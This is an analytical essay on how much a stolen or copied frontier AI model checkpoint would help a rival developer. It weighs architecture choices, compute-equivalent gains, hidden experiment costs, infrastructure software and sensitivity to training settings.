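The public evidence gives little reason to think that the released models rely on a secret that provides a hundredfold advantage in compute. A company with that advantage could train a model like Kimi K3 with a hundredth of the compute, or a far better one with the same amount. But in July 2026, K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on a broad index.

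Anthropic's figures for unreleased models don't show a sudden jump either. Its strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. That 6.9-point gain is large, but smaller than the 9.5-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. A new architecture could still explain part of the gain, or one could be in early testing with results that look ordinary.

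That last possibility is realistic because a design that helps only a little at low compute can help much more at high compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. A thief with a small budget would therefore gain less from such a design than a company that could train a very large model. The thief might even discard the design after disappointing tests.

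### Evidence that a known design works

A checkpoint can also be valuable even if every idea in it has already been published, because it shows which of many published ideas a company trusted enough to use in an expensive training run. An early look at K3's config, for example, would have shown that Moonshot used no position encoding in any layer of a frontier-level model.

Knowing which design a leading company chose could save a developer a lot of testing. Trying five designs at a tenth of the final run's budget each would cost half as much as the final run, and the developer might be able to skip most of those tests.

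Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress depends on research labor and research compute:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If copying a rival's choices made half of a company's experiments unnecessary, the effect would be similar to doubling its research compute. In this model, progress would be 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast. This estimate is generous, because most research experiments test data and training methods, which the checkpoint wouldn't help with.

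A company's choice also doesn't prove that a design is the best one. K3 still has the 64 numbers per token that DeepSeek used for RoPE, although it doesn't use RoPE. Meta's Muse Spark stores a larger cache than several open models. Both choices may have had good practical reasons, but someone copying them from the files wouldn't know those reasons.

Open releases now provide much of the evidence that a stolen checkpoint would. A stolen one adds the most when it shows a design at a larger scale than any public model, or when it arrives well before a public release.

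### What a copier would still have to find out

A finished model shows that its design can work, but not how much the design contributed. Measuring a compute-equivalent gain requires at least two models, one with the design and one without it, and a company's checkpoint is only one of them. The comparison models are usually small, and developers rarely keep them with the model they serve.

To find out how a gain changes with scale, a copier would need to train several sizes of each architecture. This takes many runs even for tiny models. Just to choose learning rates, Gundlach and colleagues trained each architecture at 11 sizes with 8 rates, or 88 short runs per architecture. A final checkpoint doesn't include the results of such runs.

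The architecture also doesn't reveal the experiments that failed. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total spending on hardware. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek used the hardware for other work too, but the final run was clearly a small part of the cost of developing V3. A copier who changed the design for a different budget or different chips could easily repeat mistakes the original developer had already made.

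Large training runs also need software that keeps thousands of chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that improvements to this software can fail to show up in measures of efficiency. As its chips get faster and more numerous, a company may have to keep improving the software just to use the same share of their capacity. Someone copying the company's architecture would learn very little about that software from it.

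Training settings can matter as much as the design. Patel and Han saw sudden gradient spikes when they trained their version of GPT-3's recipe on one dataset. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with the SGD optimizer at batch sizes (the number of texts processed per step) above 128. With smaller batches and other settings from an earlier study, SGD needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. The wrong settings could therefore more than cancel out the benefit a copier expected from a stolen architecture.
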